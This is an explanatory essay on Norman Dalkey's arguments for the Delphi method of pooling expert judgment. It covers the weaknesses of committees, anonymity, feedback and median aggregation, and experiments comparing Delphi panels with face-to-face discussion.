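# Norman Dalkey's case for the Delphi method: anonymity, iteration, controlled feedback and statistical aggregation

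## What did Dalkey think was wrong with committees?

The Delphi method gets one estimate from a group of experts without bringing them together. Each expert answers a questionnaire privately, sees a summary of the group's answers, and answers again. According to EBSCO's *Delphi method*, Olaf Helmer (1910–2011) and Norman Dalkey (1915–2004) developed it in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a non-profit research institute in Santa Monica, California, that advised the US Air Force. The name comes from the Greek oracle, but in *The Delphi Method* (1969) Dalkey called it "somewhat misleading" because he saw little that was oracular in the procedure. He roughly guessed that well over a hundred Delphi studies were finished, under way or planned by 1969, most of them industrial forecasts of new technology.

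Dalkey also ran many of the early experiments on whether the method works. His case for it begins with how people usually get expert advice, which is by trusting one adviser or convening a committee. He thought both were bad ways to handle a question that nobody can answer for certain.

### A Delphi exercise, round by round

Dalkey (1967), in *Delphi*, a short paper for a forecasting symposium in New Mexico, described a typical exercise. It opens with a questionnaire that asks for numbers, such as the year in which some technology will arrive or the probability that it will arrive by a given date. The organisers summarise the first-round answers with the median, which has as many answers above it as below, and the interquartile range, which spans the middle half of the answers. If eleven engineers each name a year, and their answers are put in order from earliest to latest, the median is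 the sixth answer and the interquartile range runs from the third to the ninth. The organisers send these figures to every member, without names, and ask them to revise their first estimates where that seems appropriate.

In later rounds, the organisers ask anyone whose answer lies far from the median (outside the interquartile range, for instance) to justify it. They summarise the justifications, send them to everybody and invite counter-arguments. Then they circulate the counter-arguments and collect another set of estimates. Members usually also rate their own confidence or competence on the questions. The median of the last round is the group's answer, but nobody has to agree with it. Dalkey regarded a remaining spread of opinion as the normal outcome.

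The Air Force sponsored the first Delphi exercise, which was about nuclear war. In the task, reproduced in *The Delphi Method* (Linstone and Turoff, 1975), experts had to take the point of view of a Soviet strategic planner, choose the best set of American industrial targets, and estimate how many atomic bombs it would take to cut munitions output by a prescribed amount. The alternative was a computer model almost too large for the machines of the early 1950s, and its results would still have depended mostly on guesses about Soviet intelligence and policy.

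According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the panel had seven members: four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. Their first estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs, a hundredfold difference. By the end, the estimates ranged from 167 to 360, about a twofold difference.

RAND's report on the exercise is dated November 1951 and stayed secret for about ten years. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) then described the exercise in *Management Science*, and Khodyakov (2023) lists it as the first journal article on the method. The narrowing from 5,000 to 360 is impressive, but nobody could check it against a true answer. Dalkey conceded that when no one can confirm the estimates, the organisers can report only that opinions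 converged. He did see another use for the bombing exercise, which produced the outline of a model of strategic bombing that was later developed into a detailed one.

### Knowledge, opinion and speculation

Dalkey wrote for people in government and industry who have to act on advice from an "advice community" of in-house staff, outside consultants, academics and anyone else who seems relevant. Some of their advice rests on solid observation or established scientific principle, but a great deal of it is opinion. Dalkey's practical sign of opinion was that equally competent people are likely to answer the same question differently. He added that experts can also agree when they have little to go on, so agreement doesn't show that an answer is more than opinion. When advisers disagree, the decision maker has a handful of conflicting estimates and no obvious way to base a policy on them.

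In 1967 he preferred not to define opinion any more precisely than that. Two years later Dalkey sorted the inputs to a decision by how much evidence stands behind them:

- Knowledge has a great deal of evidence behind it. The experimentally confirmed propositions of natural science are the model, but he also counted much of common sense (unsupported objects fall) and of ordinary technology.
- Speculation has little or none.
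- Opinion lies between the two. There is some basis for believing it, but not enough to call it knowledge.

The probability that a claim is true is high for knowledge, middling for opinion and low for speculation. Dalkey admitted that the boundaries are fuzzy and that no practical, objective measure of the scale existed. He still preferred three classes to the common habit of treating everything that isn't knowledge as mere speculation.

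Dalkey thought opinion needed methods of its own because policy analysts had decent methods for knowledge but almost none for opinion. They used the good data in their calculations and left the "intangibles" to the final step, interpreting the results, where somebody was supposed to apply judgment, insight or wisdom. Nobody explained what those words meant or set a standard for doing it well. Dalkey suspected that they were flattering names for kinds of opinion. If so, a good share of every policy study rested on material that no one had a technique for handling and that had a fair chance of being false.

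This complaint about practice is persuasive, but his attempt to back it with data is weaker. He gave students "almanac questions", whose numerical answers can be checked and which the subjects could estimate but did not know, such as the number of telephones in use in Africa in 1965. He had expected hard science students to do better than humanities students, reported the reverse, and took this as one more sign that methods suited to knowledge may fail on opinion. But the reversal holds only for the men. Male humanities students averaged the 75th percentile for accuracy, against the 44th for male physical science students. Female humanities students averaged the 26th, the lowest of any group, and the only woman in the physical sciences scored 71.

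### The trouble with one adviser

One way to deal with conflicting experts is to pick one and ignore the rest. Dalkey observed that people choose the expert on grounds ranging from personal friendship to "lustre within the community", and that the practice usually guarantees a certain uniformity. This uniformity comes from discarding the other answers. He thought relying on a single expert was clearly dangerous in "soft" areas.

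Dalkey later turned this objection into something close to a proof. Suppose a decision maker has a panel of experts, cannot tell which of them knows more, and can either pick one at random or take the median of all their estimates. If the median is too low, everyone who answered at or below it is at least as far from the truth as the median is, and those people make up at least half the panel. The same reasoning applies in reverse if the median is too high. The median is therefore always at least as close to the truth as half the experts. When the estimates fall on both sides of the truth, the median generally beats more than half, because it also beats the people who missed badly in the other direction. The mean's error is never larger than the average error of the individuals, because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel.

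Dalkey rightly called this a very weak statement, because it compares the median with an expert chosen at random. A decision maker who could identify the best-informed person on the panel would have no reason to settle for the median, so the case for using it depends largely on how hard that person is to identify.

Dalkey's experiments suggest that identifying the better estimators in advance is fairly hard, at least among students answering almanac questions. A student's accuracy on the odd-numbered questions correlated with accuracy on the even-numbered ones at only about 0.4 to 0.6. Some people do estimate better than others, but over twenty questions luck hides much of the difference. Self-ratings were not a dependable guide either. In 1967 Dalkey reported that the more confident members, as a subgroup, did slightly but consistently better than the whole group, but the experiments he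 published in 1969 did not confirm this in every case. Real advisers have track records and colleagues who know their work, so a minister choosing an economist may be better placed than Dalkey was with his students, though his data don't show how much better.

His second worry about the lone adviser was repeatability. Another analyst who ran the same study with different but equally good experts should get much the same result, as a second laboratory should when it repeats an experiment. There is little reason to expect that when each study uses only one expert.

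### Three faults of committees

A group holds at least as much relevant information as any one of its members, so several heads should be better than one if someone can combine what they know. But Dalkey acknowledged that a group also holds at least as much misinformation as any one member, and that a bad procedure may pool the misinformation. The traditional procedure is the committee. Dalkey found three faults in it and designed a feature of Delphi to counter each. Anonymity was meant to limit the influence of dominant individuals, controlled feedback to reduce noise, and a statistical group answer to reduce the pressure to conform.

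In 1967 Dalkey supported this list with a single reference, the psychologist Norman Maier's review article "Assets and Liabilities in Group Problem Solving", published that July. It was an odd choice for a case against committees, because Maier also credited groups with more knowledge than any one member has, more ways of approaching a problem, and a better chance that people will understand and accept the decision. The liabilities he listed were social pressure, domination by individuals, members' wish to win the argument, and the tendency for the first popular solution to be adopted whatever its quality. Maier wanted to keep discussion, but under a leader who would manage the process and stay out of the substance.

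**The dominant individual.** Dalkey claimed that the member who talks most has a large influence on the group's opinion and may even determine it, and that success in influencing the group has no significant correlation with competence. By 1969 he was claiming "very little correlation" between talking and knowledge. Maier's review supports both claims. He described how one person in a leaderless group tends to gain a disproportionate share of influence by talking more, persuading better or refusing to give up, and he saw no link between these traits and skill at solving the problem. If that is right, a dominated committee is not much better than a single adviser picked at random, and the argument about the median applies to it directly.

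The word "leaderless" matters here because Maier thought a trained leader could prevent much of the damage. Sackman (1974), a later critic inside RAND, similarly complained in *Delphi Assessment* that the discussion groups in one much-cited comparison with Delphi had no leader, and that electing a chairman might have changed the results. There is good evidence for this fault in badly run meetings, but it is much less clear whether well-run meetings share it.

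In 1969 Dalkey wrote that numerous studies in the previous two decades had demonstrated the difficulties of face-to-face discussion in general. He cited a different survey for this, a 1954 handbook chapter by the psychologists Harold Kelley and John Thibaut. The chapter was too early to cover most of those two decades, and he took no figures from it.

Dalkey objected to the **noise** in committee discussions. In 1967 he used the word for irrelevant or redundant material that hides the useful things people say. In 1969 he used it for talk that serves the interests of individuals or the group, even when it sounds like work on the problem. He thought much of the talk in a discussion was of this kind and could bias the result. While repetition wastes attention, a department head who talks up a pet project may push the estimate in a particular direction.

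Noise is also the fault with the least support. Dalkey remarked that it had received less attention in the literature than domination. The closest idea in Maier is the wish to win the argument, which fits only the second meaning of noise. When Dalkey ran discussion groups at RAND in the summer of 1967, he obtained no adequate measure of dominance, noise or pressure for consensus. He relied on his impression, from watching the groups, that all three were present.

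Dalkey partly acknowledged a further difficulty in a footnote. Committees also coordinate action, spread responsibility and formulate policy, and he asked readers not to apply his argument directly to those functions. Talk about who wants what is noise when a group is estimating a number, but it may be the main business of a committee that must also get several departments to act together.

**Conformity pressure.** Dalkey also changed this complaint between the two papers. In 1967 he objected to group pressure that "puts a premium on compromise", and in 1969 to pressure for conformity. Compromise need not hurt accuracy much, since splitting the difference between two estimates is a crude form of averaging. Conformity is worse, because a member with the right answer may drop it just because the others disagree.

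As evidence of this fault, Dalkey cited experiments by the social psychologist Solomon Asch, which he said showed the distortion of individual judgment "in dramatic fashion". Dalkey gave no figures, but Asch's fullest report, the 1956 monograph *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, does. Asch showed a group of students a line and asked each in turn to say aloud which of three other lines matched its length. All but one of the students were his accomplices, and on 12 of the 18 trials they all gave the same wrong answer. The 123 real subjects went along with the majority on about 37 percent of those 12 trials, though about a quarter of them never did. People who judged the same lines without a group were wrong less than 1 percent of the time.

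These results show that a unanimous group can make people deny what they see, but they apply less directly to expert committees than Dalkey implied. Asch scripted the majority, allowed no discussion and used a question with an obvious answer, so a subject who went along with the majority was nearly always making a mistake. In the area of opinion, where nobody can see the answer, another expert's estimate is evidence, and moving towards it may be sensible.

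An older experiment by Muzafer Sherif is better evidence for the third fault than the study Dalkey chose, because the subjects really were unsure. Sherif put people in a dark room with a fixed point of light, which seems to drift when the eye has nothing to compare it with, and asked how far it moved. As Sackman recounts, people who had first judged alone and then heard one another's estimates, in groups of two or three, converged on a common figure within a few sessions. Sackman used the experiment against Dalkey, though. Hearing one another's estimates was enough to make Sherif's subjects converge, with no need for an argument or a domineering colleague, and a Delphi panel gets the group's estimates after every round.

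## How were anonymity, feedback and aggregation supposed to help?

In 1967 and 1969, Dalkey matched three features of Delphi (anonymity, controlled feedback and a statistical group response) to the three faults of committees. He counted the repetition of rounds as part of feedback. Later writers often count four features. Linstone and Turoff, for example, list feedback, an assessment of the group's view, a chance to revise, and some degree of anonymity. Listing revision separately from feedback is more exact, because an organiser can ask people to reconsider their answers without showing them anyone else's.

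*Group Judgment Technology*, a research proposal by Dalkey and Shure from about 1972, describes the early emphasis on anonymity, iteration and feedback as a set of intuitive "fixes" for problems that people had noticed informally. The pairing of fixes with problems was therefore less deliberate than it looks on paper. The fixes could still be right, but each one needs its own argument.

### What each feature was meant to do

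Anonymity was meant to limit the influence of dominant individuals. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, required only that the organisers not attribute opinions to specific individuals when reporting them to the group. A senior or talkative member can still write a forceful justification, but the others read it without knowing whose it is, and its author still contributes only one estimate to the final median. OBrien (1978), in *The Delphi Technique and Educational Planning*, quotes the forecaster Joseph Martino on another advantage, that people feel less inhibited about changing a position when nobody knows they held it.

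Organisers can undo some of this by asking members how confident they are. In another passage that OBrien quotes, Encel, Marstrand and Page objected that one of the committee's problems comes back if organisers then give much more weight to the confident members.

Controlled feedback was meant to reduce noise by limiting what circulates. In Dalkey's experiments, the basic feedback on each question was the median and the two quartiles, which left no room to argue for a department's budget. Applied studies usually circulate edited reasons as well, so the organisers have to decide which remarks are noise, and a careless editor could drop an important objection. Sackman complained that Delphi filters and neutralises arguments in this way, and that a member can finish the exercise without defending any answers. He thought this did most harm on new subjects, where experts most need to argue. His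 complaint fits a numbers-only exercise better than the fuller procedure Dalkey described in 1967, in which members with outlying answers have to justify them and the others can reply.

The statistical response was meant to relieve conformity pressure by making agreement unnecessary. In a committee that has to agree, a lone dissenter holds everyone else up and so feels pressure to give way. Delphi's organisers can compute a median however far apart the answers are, so nobody has to give way, and Dalkey therefore did not seek unanimity. The relief is only partial, because members see the group's median before they give their last answer. In 1967 Dalkey listed social pressure among the things "clearly at work" when opinions converge.

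In 1969 Dalkey gave another, "probably more important" reason for using a statistic, which is that it ensures the final response represents every member's opinion. A quiet engineer's estimate may not affect a committee's conclusion, but in a Delphi exercise it counts as much as the chairman's.

The median reflects each member's opinion only in a limited way. If five people answer 10, 20, 40, 80 and 1,000, the median is 40, and it stays at 40 if the last person says a million instead. Each answer counts equally as higher or lower, but how much higher or lower makes no difference. Organisers can lose more of the panel's opinion when they report the results. Sackman pointed out that a graph of the interquartile range leaves out half the answers, including the "embarrassingly long tails". Derian and Morize, whose work OBrien reviews, found that opinions clustered in consistent subgroups and suggested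 that decision makers would learn more from those than from one central figure. Dalkey similarly wondered in a footnote whether decision makers should look at the full distribution.

### The arithmetic of aggregation

Dalkey's strongest argument for a statistical answer is a pair of guarantees about the median and the mean, which follow from arithmetic alone and hold for any set of numerical estimates.

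| | Error if the true value is 50 | Error if the true value is 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert who says 10 | 40 | 1,990 |
| Expert who says 20 | 30 | 1,980 |
| Expert who says 40 | 10 | 1,960 |
| Expert who says 80 | 30 | 1,920 |
| Expert who says 1,000 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Average individual error | 212 | 1,770 |
| Median (40) | 10 | 1,960 |
| Mean (230) | 180 | 1,770 |

When the true value is 50, the median is too low by 10. It is guaranteed to be at least as close to the truth as half the group, which here means the three experts with the lowest answers, including the one who gave the median. It is also closer than the answers of 80 and 1,000.

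The mean is 230, which misses by 180, while the experts miss by 212 on average. To get the mean's error, add up the individual errors with their signs (−40, −30, −10, +30 and +950) and divide the total of 900 by five. The average individual error ignores the signs, so nothing cancels and the total is 1,060. In symbols, for estimates x₁ to xₙ and a true value T:

|(x₁ + … + xₙ)/n − T| ≤ (|x₁ − T| + … + |xₙ − T|)/n

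This result is easy to overstate. The mean's error is smaller than the average error of 212, but four of the five experts missed by 40 or less, so a decision maker who picked one at random would have had an 80 percent chance of doing better than the mean. The single answer of 1,000 accounts for most of both the mean's error and the average error.

The median's error can also be larger than the average individual error. If three experts say 50, 100 and 100, and the truth is 50, the median misses by 50 and the experts miss by about 33 on average. Dalkey noted that the two guarantees are not equivalent and that the better criterion depends on the decision. A planner whose losses grow in proportion to the size of the mistake should care about average error, while one who only wants good odds of being closer to the truth than a randomly chosen adviser should care about the median's guarantee.

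Answers like 1,000 were common in Dalkey's data, where students' answers to the same almanac question often differed by a factor of 10,000. The pattern of answers suggested to him that the students were thinking in ratios, so he measured most errors on a logarithmic scale, on which 25 and 100 are equally far from 50. The matching average is the geometric mean, which is about 58 for the five experts, much closer to 50 than the ordinary mean of 230. The guarantee for the ordinary mean also applies to the geometric mean, because the logarithms' errors cancel in the same way. In his experiments the geometric mean was slightly less accurate than the median, which he had already called the most useful index tried so far.

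If the true value is 2,000, both guarantees still hold but are not much use, because all five experts are too low. The mean's error equals the average individual error, since there are no overestimates to offset the underestimates. The median is at least as accurate as the three lowest estimates, but less accurate than the estimates of 80 and 1,000, even though 1,000 had looked absurd.

Dalkey thought the range of answers was very likely to include the truth in practice. That is plausible when answers are as scattered as his students' were, but most of the answers can still be too low or too high. Dalkey and Shure reported a general tendency to underestimate uncertain numbers. Replacing the median with the 63rd percentile, a somewhat higher answer, reduced the logarithmic error by about 30 percent on average. An improvement that large from one fixed correction means that many of the errors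 were in the same direction, and taking the median can't cancel those.

### Do more heads help?

Dalkey also tested how much the size of a group matters. He formed artificial groups by drawing at random from his subjects' answers, took each group's median, and computed the average error for each group size. He described the gains from adding members as "quite large", and the error was still falling at 29 members, the largest size he tried. In 1967 he had suspected that there might be an optimal size, because extra members bring extra misinformation and poor ways of approaching the problem, and some experiments with small discussion groups had suggested the same. His later results show no such optimum up to 29 members, at least when members contribute only a number.

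Dalkey tested reliability by drawing pairs of groups of the same size, correlating their medians over twenty questions and averaging the correlations. Reliability rose steadily with group size, and he could not explain why the rise was nearly linear between three and eleven members.

This is good evidence that pooling more answers helps, but it comes from random draws. Dalkey said groups should be more reliable than individuals if the organisers select members at random and opinion in the wider pool isn't badly distorted, but he conceded that small advisory groups are probably never chosen that way. Dalkey and Shure noted that organisers usually find panellists by asking for nominations, and that people tend to nominate experts who agree with them. A panel of twenty recruited this way may provide far fewer than twenty independent opinions.

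A reliable procedure can still be inaccurate, since two groups can agree because they share a mistake. Dalkey thought that people who praised groups usually overlooked the misinformation a group holds. Pooling doesn't separate misinformation from good information, so another part of the procedure has to. In 1967 he wrote that part of the process should be the "active suppression of misinformation", but admitted that he could not tell whether Delphi included a mechanism for it.

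Taking the median of the panel's answers limits the effect of a few extreme ones and lets errors in opposite directions offset each other. It does not correct a mistake that most of the panel shares.

A 1938 study by McGregor, whose results Sackman reproduced, shows how badly averaging can fail. McGregor asked people to predict a future membership figure. Among those who had no past figures, 30 percent predicted a million or more and 21 percent predicted 50,000 or fewer, and the answers clustered so little that a mean would have been meaningless. Among those who had the correct figures for the previous five years, 83 percent predicted between 30,000 and 40,000, and the mean was 35,100. Among those given figures five times too large, 76 percent predicted between 150,000 and 200,000, and the mean was 172,000. The misinformed people agreed with one another almost as closely as the informed ones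 did, and no method of averaging their answers would have produced the right one.

Experts can also come to share an error in less contrived ways. In his chapter of the 1975 handbook, Dalkey remarked that two experts might have read the same book the day before. He added that nobody had studied how well anonymity or random selection reduces this kind of dependence. Anonymity can stop one member from swaying another during the exercise, but it can't remove the influence of something both read beforehand.

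### Anonymity and accountability

Dalkey had a second argument for anonymity, unrelated to dominant individuals. He wrote in 1969 that anonymity and a group response allow "a sharing of responsibility that is refreshing" and that frees respondents from their inhibitions. An engineer who privately doubts that her company's product will work can say so without answering for it at the next staff meeting. Dalkey also said, from his own experience and that of other practitioners, that groups accept Delphi results more readily than a consensus reached through more direct interaction. An experiment by Miner that OBrien describes only partly supports this claim. Delphi came second of three methods for acceptance, behind Problem Centered Leadership.

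Sackman thought that what Dalkey called refreshing was a way of avoiding blame. In 1974 he described Delphi as "circular buck-passing". The director can say that the findings are the group's opinion, each panellist can blame nameless colleagues for any finding he dislikes, and the client can deny any part in the results. Sackman wanted directors to answer for flaws in the method and for overselling the findings, panellists for lending their reputations to unreliable forecasts, and clients for paying for such forecasts and accepting them uncritically.

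He also argued that anonymity can hide who is on the panel. Directors find it easiest to recruit colleagues and acquaintances, and people who work in a field usually want it to look important. He cited a study of multinational computer systems by Nanus, Wooten and Borko, who admitted that their 56 panellists, most of them active in the field, were probably somewhat biased towards promoting it. He thought the director should have to show that a panel is not such a narrow circle.

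Delphi's defenders replied to Sackman. According to OBrien, *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* gave an entire issue to responses in 1975, and Helmer called Sackman's critique a "singularly vituperative attack" based almost entirely on misconception. Helmer accepted that many criticisms of Delphi were justified but rejected Sackman's completely. OBrien quotes no answer from him on accountability, though the charge deserves one. Dalkey had conceded that systematic procedures give the results an air of objectivity that "may or may not be spurious", which is close to Sackman's point about the director who hides behind the method.

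But Sackman's objection is strongest against complete secrecy, and guarding against dominant individuals only requires that members not know whose opinion they are reading during the exercise. Organisers can still publish the list of panellists. Irene Jillson's study of drug-abuse policy, in Linstone and Turoff's handbook, partly did this by naming the offices that several of its 39 panellists held, and it broke down some results by type of panellist. Organisers could also publish signed estimates after the last round, so that readers could later check who had been right.

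Signed estimates would remove the shared responsibility that Dalkey valued, and might also make experts less candid. OBrien counted 19 studies from 1936 to 1974 that compared anonymous with identified answers to questionnaires. Thirteen found no difference, and most of the others reported a difference of little practical importance. These were ordinary questionnaires, however, and an expert may be more guarded about a signed forecast that colleagues and employers will read. Even so, given these results, the burden of proof is on anyone who says that experts will be honest only if nobody can ever trace their answers.

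## Are anonymous panels more accurate than open discussion?

In open discussion, people talk face to face until they settle on an answer. Its advantage over a questionnaire is that people can tell one another much more. When Dalkey first compared the two methods, at RAND in the summer of 1967, he presumed that discussion would produce better estimates if its format limited the usual faults of committees.

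### Ten students and twenty questions

His subjects were ten graduate students working at RAND as summer consultants, split into two groups of five. Both groups answered twenty almanac questions in four blocks of five, with about two and a half hours for each block. In each block, one group discussed the questions while the other filled in questionnaires, so each group answered ten questions by each method.

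Each discussion group drew a new leader by lot for every question. The leader wrote on a blackboard everything the members thought relevant, then listed as many ways of working out the answer as the group could think of. The group made an estimate by each method and tried to agree on a single figure. The groups reached agreement on all but one of the twenty questions. Members of the questionnaire group sat in separate cubicles and gave four rounds of estimates, seeing the medians and quartiles after each round. Between the first two rounds, each member could also put two questions to the others.

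The questionnaire median was closer to the truth on 13 of the 20 questions, and the discussion groups' answer was closer on the other 7. Luck could easily account for this difference. If the methods were equally good, each question would be like a coin toss, and twenty tosses split 13–7 or more unevenly about 26 percent of the time.

Dalkey did find a statistically significant difference on one measure. He divided each group estimate by the true answer, ranked all 40 estimates by accuracy and compared the sums of the ranks. The questionnaires were more accurate at the .05 level, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large no more than one time in twenty. His other measures showed no significant difference, and when several tests are run, the probability that at least one will reach .05 by chance is higher than 5 percent. The comparison also involved only ten people, so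 one unusually well-informed or stubborn student could have affected many of the answers.

The questionnaire groups were more accurate on the second round than on the fourth, which is a problem for a method that relies on repeated rounds. Dalkey couldn't tell whether the students were tired or had already used everything relevant they knew and were drifting from one guess to another.

He still concluded that if the discussion groups had begun by writing down anonymous guesses, the median of those guesses would have been more accurate than the answer they agreed on after a fairly thorough discussion. The discussion groups made no such guesses, so he was presumably relying on the other group's first-round answers to the same questions. Because opening guesses come before any feedback or repeated rounds, his conclusion supports simple averaging at least as much as it supports Delphi.

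### Feedback first, then discussion

Dalkey wondered whether five people were too many for a good discussion. In 1968 he asked 23 people for private estimates on 20 questions, showed them the panel's medians and quartiles, and asked for a second estimate. He then split them into seven groups of three and one pair. He warned the groups about the known hazards of discussion, had them discuss the questions one at a time, and asked everyone for a third private estimate. The table shows how the accuracy of the medians changed.

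| Number of questions on which the median became | After feedback (round 1 to 2) | After discussion (round 2 to 3) | Overall (round 1 to 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate | 8 | 9 | 11 |
| Neither | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Less accurate | 4 | 8 | 9 |

Feedback improved four more medians than it harmed, while feedback and discussion together improved only two more than they harmed. Dalkey inferred that the panel would have improved more without the discussion. He admitted that the picture was less clear-cut than in the first experiment, and the table barely supports his inference. Discussion improved nine medians and harmed eight, and these counts ignore the size of each change. Discussion also always came after feedback, so it had to improve on estimates that had already been corrected once.

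### Campbell's economic forecasts

Dalkey's best numerical evidence came from an experiment Robert Campbell ran for his 1966 doctoral dissertation at UCLA. Campbell had graduate students, some with business experience, make short-range forecasts of 16 economic indices. Some groups used Delphi, while the others could talk freely and use whatever methods they liked. By the fourth round, the Delphi forecasts were more accurate on 13 indices and the other groups' forecasts on 2.

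A split that uneven would occur by chance less than 1 percent of the time if the outcomes were independent. They probably weren't, because economic indices tend to move together, so a group that is right about one is likely to be right about several. Campbell also left the "normal" procedures undefined, so it is hard to say what Delphi outperformed. Dalkey claimed only that the result favoured controlled over informal interaction.

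Campbell then brought each team together, gave it four or five of the indices to discuss, and asked for an agreed forecast. Discussion made the Delphi teams' forecasts worse in seven of nine cases, but improved the other teams' forecasts in six of nine.

Dalkey counted these sessions as evidence that discussion degrades estimates, although half of them support the opposite conclusion. The results could also have arisen without discussion being harmful in itself. Perhaps the Delphi teams had already pooled what they knew and had little to gain from talking, while the others still had something to learn. Or the pattern may just be regression to the mean. A forecast already close to the truth has more room to get worse than to get better, so almost any revision would tend to hurt the more accurate teams and help the less accurate ones.

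Dalkey concluded from the three experiments that discussion has no advantage over statistical aggregation, which he called "well confirmed", and that it makes estimates worse more often than not. He asked for further experiments to settle the matter. The first conclusion fairly summarizes what he saw, though experiments this small could easily have missed a real advantage. The second goes beyond his data. His later proposal, *Group Judgment Technology*, described Delphi's superiority over discussion in the RAND experiments as "slight" and reported much larger improvements from other changes, such as bigger groups and additional information.

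### Was it the talking or the need to agree?

Dalkey had no adequate measure of the three faults he saw in committees, and his experiments changed too many things at once to show why discussion did poorly. When students moved from the discussion table to cubicles, they became anonymous, but they also heard far less from each other, saw medians and quartiles, answered four times, and no longer had to agree. To isolate the effect of anonymity, Dalkey would have needed to compare two questionnaire groups that differed only in whether the feedback showed members' names beside their answers. None of these experiments included that comparison.

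The need to agree may explain why discussion can reduce accuracy, since in 1968 discussion did no visible harm when people could talk and then answer privately. Gustafson, Shukla and colleagues (1973) compared individuals, discussion groups, Delphi groups and "nominal groups", whose members estimate alone, talk, and then estimate alone again. The subjects judged how likely it was that a person of a given height or weight was male or female. According to Graefe and Armstrong (2011), in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, the nominal groups were more accurate than both the discussion groups and the Delphi groups, and Delphi did no better than ordinary discussion.

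That result hasn't held up consistently. If it had, the best procedure would be to let people talk and then keep them from negotiating an answer. But Fischer (1981) found no difference in accuracy between nominal groups and either ordinary meetings or Delphi, and Boje and Murnighan (1982) found none between nominal groups and Delphi.

### Facts and forecasts

Almanac questions are convenient for experimenters, but most people who commission a Delphi study want a forecast. Brockhoff's *The Performance of Forecasting Groups in Computer Dialogue and Face-to-face Discussion*, a chapter in Linstone and Turoff's handbook, reports a 1973 experiment that used both kinds of question. Brockhoff recruited 32 bank employees in Kiel, Germany, and divided them into four groups of five to eleven people. Everyone took part in a Delphi session at computer terminals, and all but a few later joined a face-to-face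 discussion. They answered questions about financial facts from about six months earlier, such as a share price, and forecast similar figures, mostly no more than six months ahead.

| Average error (geometric mean over the four groups) | Facts | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi groups, third round | 12.7% | 20.9% |
| Discussion groups, agreed answer | 16.7% | 16.2% |
| Discussion groups, median before talking | 16.4% | 12.6% |

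In Brockhoff's study, Delphi groups were more accurate than discussion groups on factual questions but less accurate on forecasts. However, the discussion groups' forecasts were already better than Delphi's before discussion, which then made them worse in all four groups. Brockhoff drew the questions at random from a larger stock, so the discussion groups may have had easier ones. His figures provide the missing direct test of Dalkey's claim about opening guesses, and they support it for forecasts. On factual questions, discussion made almost no difference to accuracy on average.

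Brockhoff also saw signs of the faults Dalkey had described. Members occasionally tried to settle a dispute by citing their years in banking. In the group of ten, two people offered no opinion all session and went along with the majority when the group voted. These observations come from brief notes he made after the sessions, which show that such things happen but not how much they reduce accuracy.

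### The tally by 1999 and a larger test

In *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (1999), Rowe and Wright reviewed the experiments and found that Delphi groups had outperformed ordinary discussion groups in five studies, done worse in one and tied in two. They also compared Delphi with "statistical groups", whose members never interact and whose estimates the experimenters combine. Delphi did better in twelve of those comparisons, worse in two and tied in two.

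As a count of studies, Delphi's score of five to one against discussion is weaker evidence than its score of twelve to two against simple averaging. If Delphi were no better than its rivals, a score at least as uneven as five to one would come up about 22 percent of the time, compared with about 1 percent for twelve to two. Graefe and Armstrong weakened the case against discussion further by dropping two papers that had not tested accuracy on quantitative judgments, which cut the score to three to one, still with two ties. Counting studies also gives a narrow win the same weight as a large one.

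Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured procedures. They also warned that the typical laboratory version differs in important ways from the original idea, which makes it hard to generalise about Delphi.

Graefe and Armstrong then compared four methods, using many more groups than Dalkey had. They assigned 227 students at the University of Pennsylvania to 44 groups, eleven for each method. The methods were meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets, in which people trade contracts that pay out according to the correct answer. Each group estimated ten percentages, such as the share of Americans aged 65 or over in 2000, given that it was 4.1 percent in 1900. Members of each Delphi group answered in two rounds and saw one another's estimates and comments without names.

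Delphi had the smallest average error, at 5.62 percentage points, followed by nominal groups (5.92), prediction markets (7.07) and meetings (7.21). These overall differences were not statistically significant. Delphi was significantly more accurate than meetings on two of the ten questions and significantly less accurate on none.

Graefe and Armstrong's experiment is a much better test than the one in 1967, and it suggests that Delphi's advantage over a meeting is small on questions of this kind. They thought their set-up favoured meetings, because the students had no bosses in the room and mostly drew on the same general knowledge, which left little for a structured procedure to bring out. Graefe and Armstrong expected meetings to do worse in a real hierarchy, as Dalkey would have, but their experiment couldn't test that.

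The students' ratings partly support Dalkey's claim that groups accept Delphi results more readily. Confidence in the group's answers was highest in Delphi groups and lowest in meetings. Delphi members also felt freer to participate than people in meetings. But people in meetings found their groups more cooperative and were more satisfied with the process, so an organisation might get better estimates from Delphi and still have trouble persuading its staff to use it.

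### Many small discussions instead of one

The best evidence for discussion comes from an experiment led from the stage at a TEDx event in Buenos Aires in September 2015, described in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017). In the audience, 5,180 people privately wrote down answers to eight questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, with 20 seconds for each. Groups of five then had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the eight. Finally, everyone could revise all eight private answers.

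Navajas and colleagues analysed the 280 groups with complete answers. The average of four groups' agreed answers had 49 percent less error than the average of the initial guesses of all 1,400 members. A second chance to think can't explain much of this, because averages for the questions nobody discussed improved by less than 3 percent.

The improvement appeared only when the researchers combined several groups, so it does not contradict Dalkey's claim that opening guesses beat an agreed answer. One or two agreed answers were no better than the average of the five or ten guesses behind them. Discussion had brought estimates closer together within each group but further apart between groups, so a single group could still be far off. Averaging several groups cancelled some of these errors. A decision maker who convenes one committee would get little of this benefit.

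When averaged, the private answers people gave after talking were generally even more accurate than the answers the groups agreed on, though this varied by question. This fits the suspicion that committees are less accurate partly because their members have to agree.

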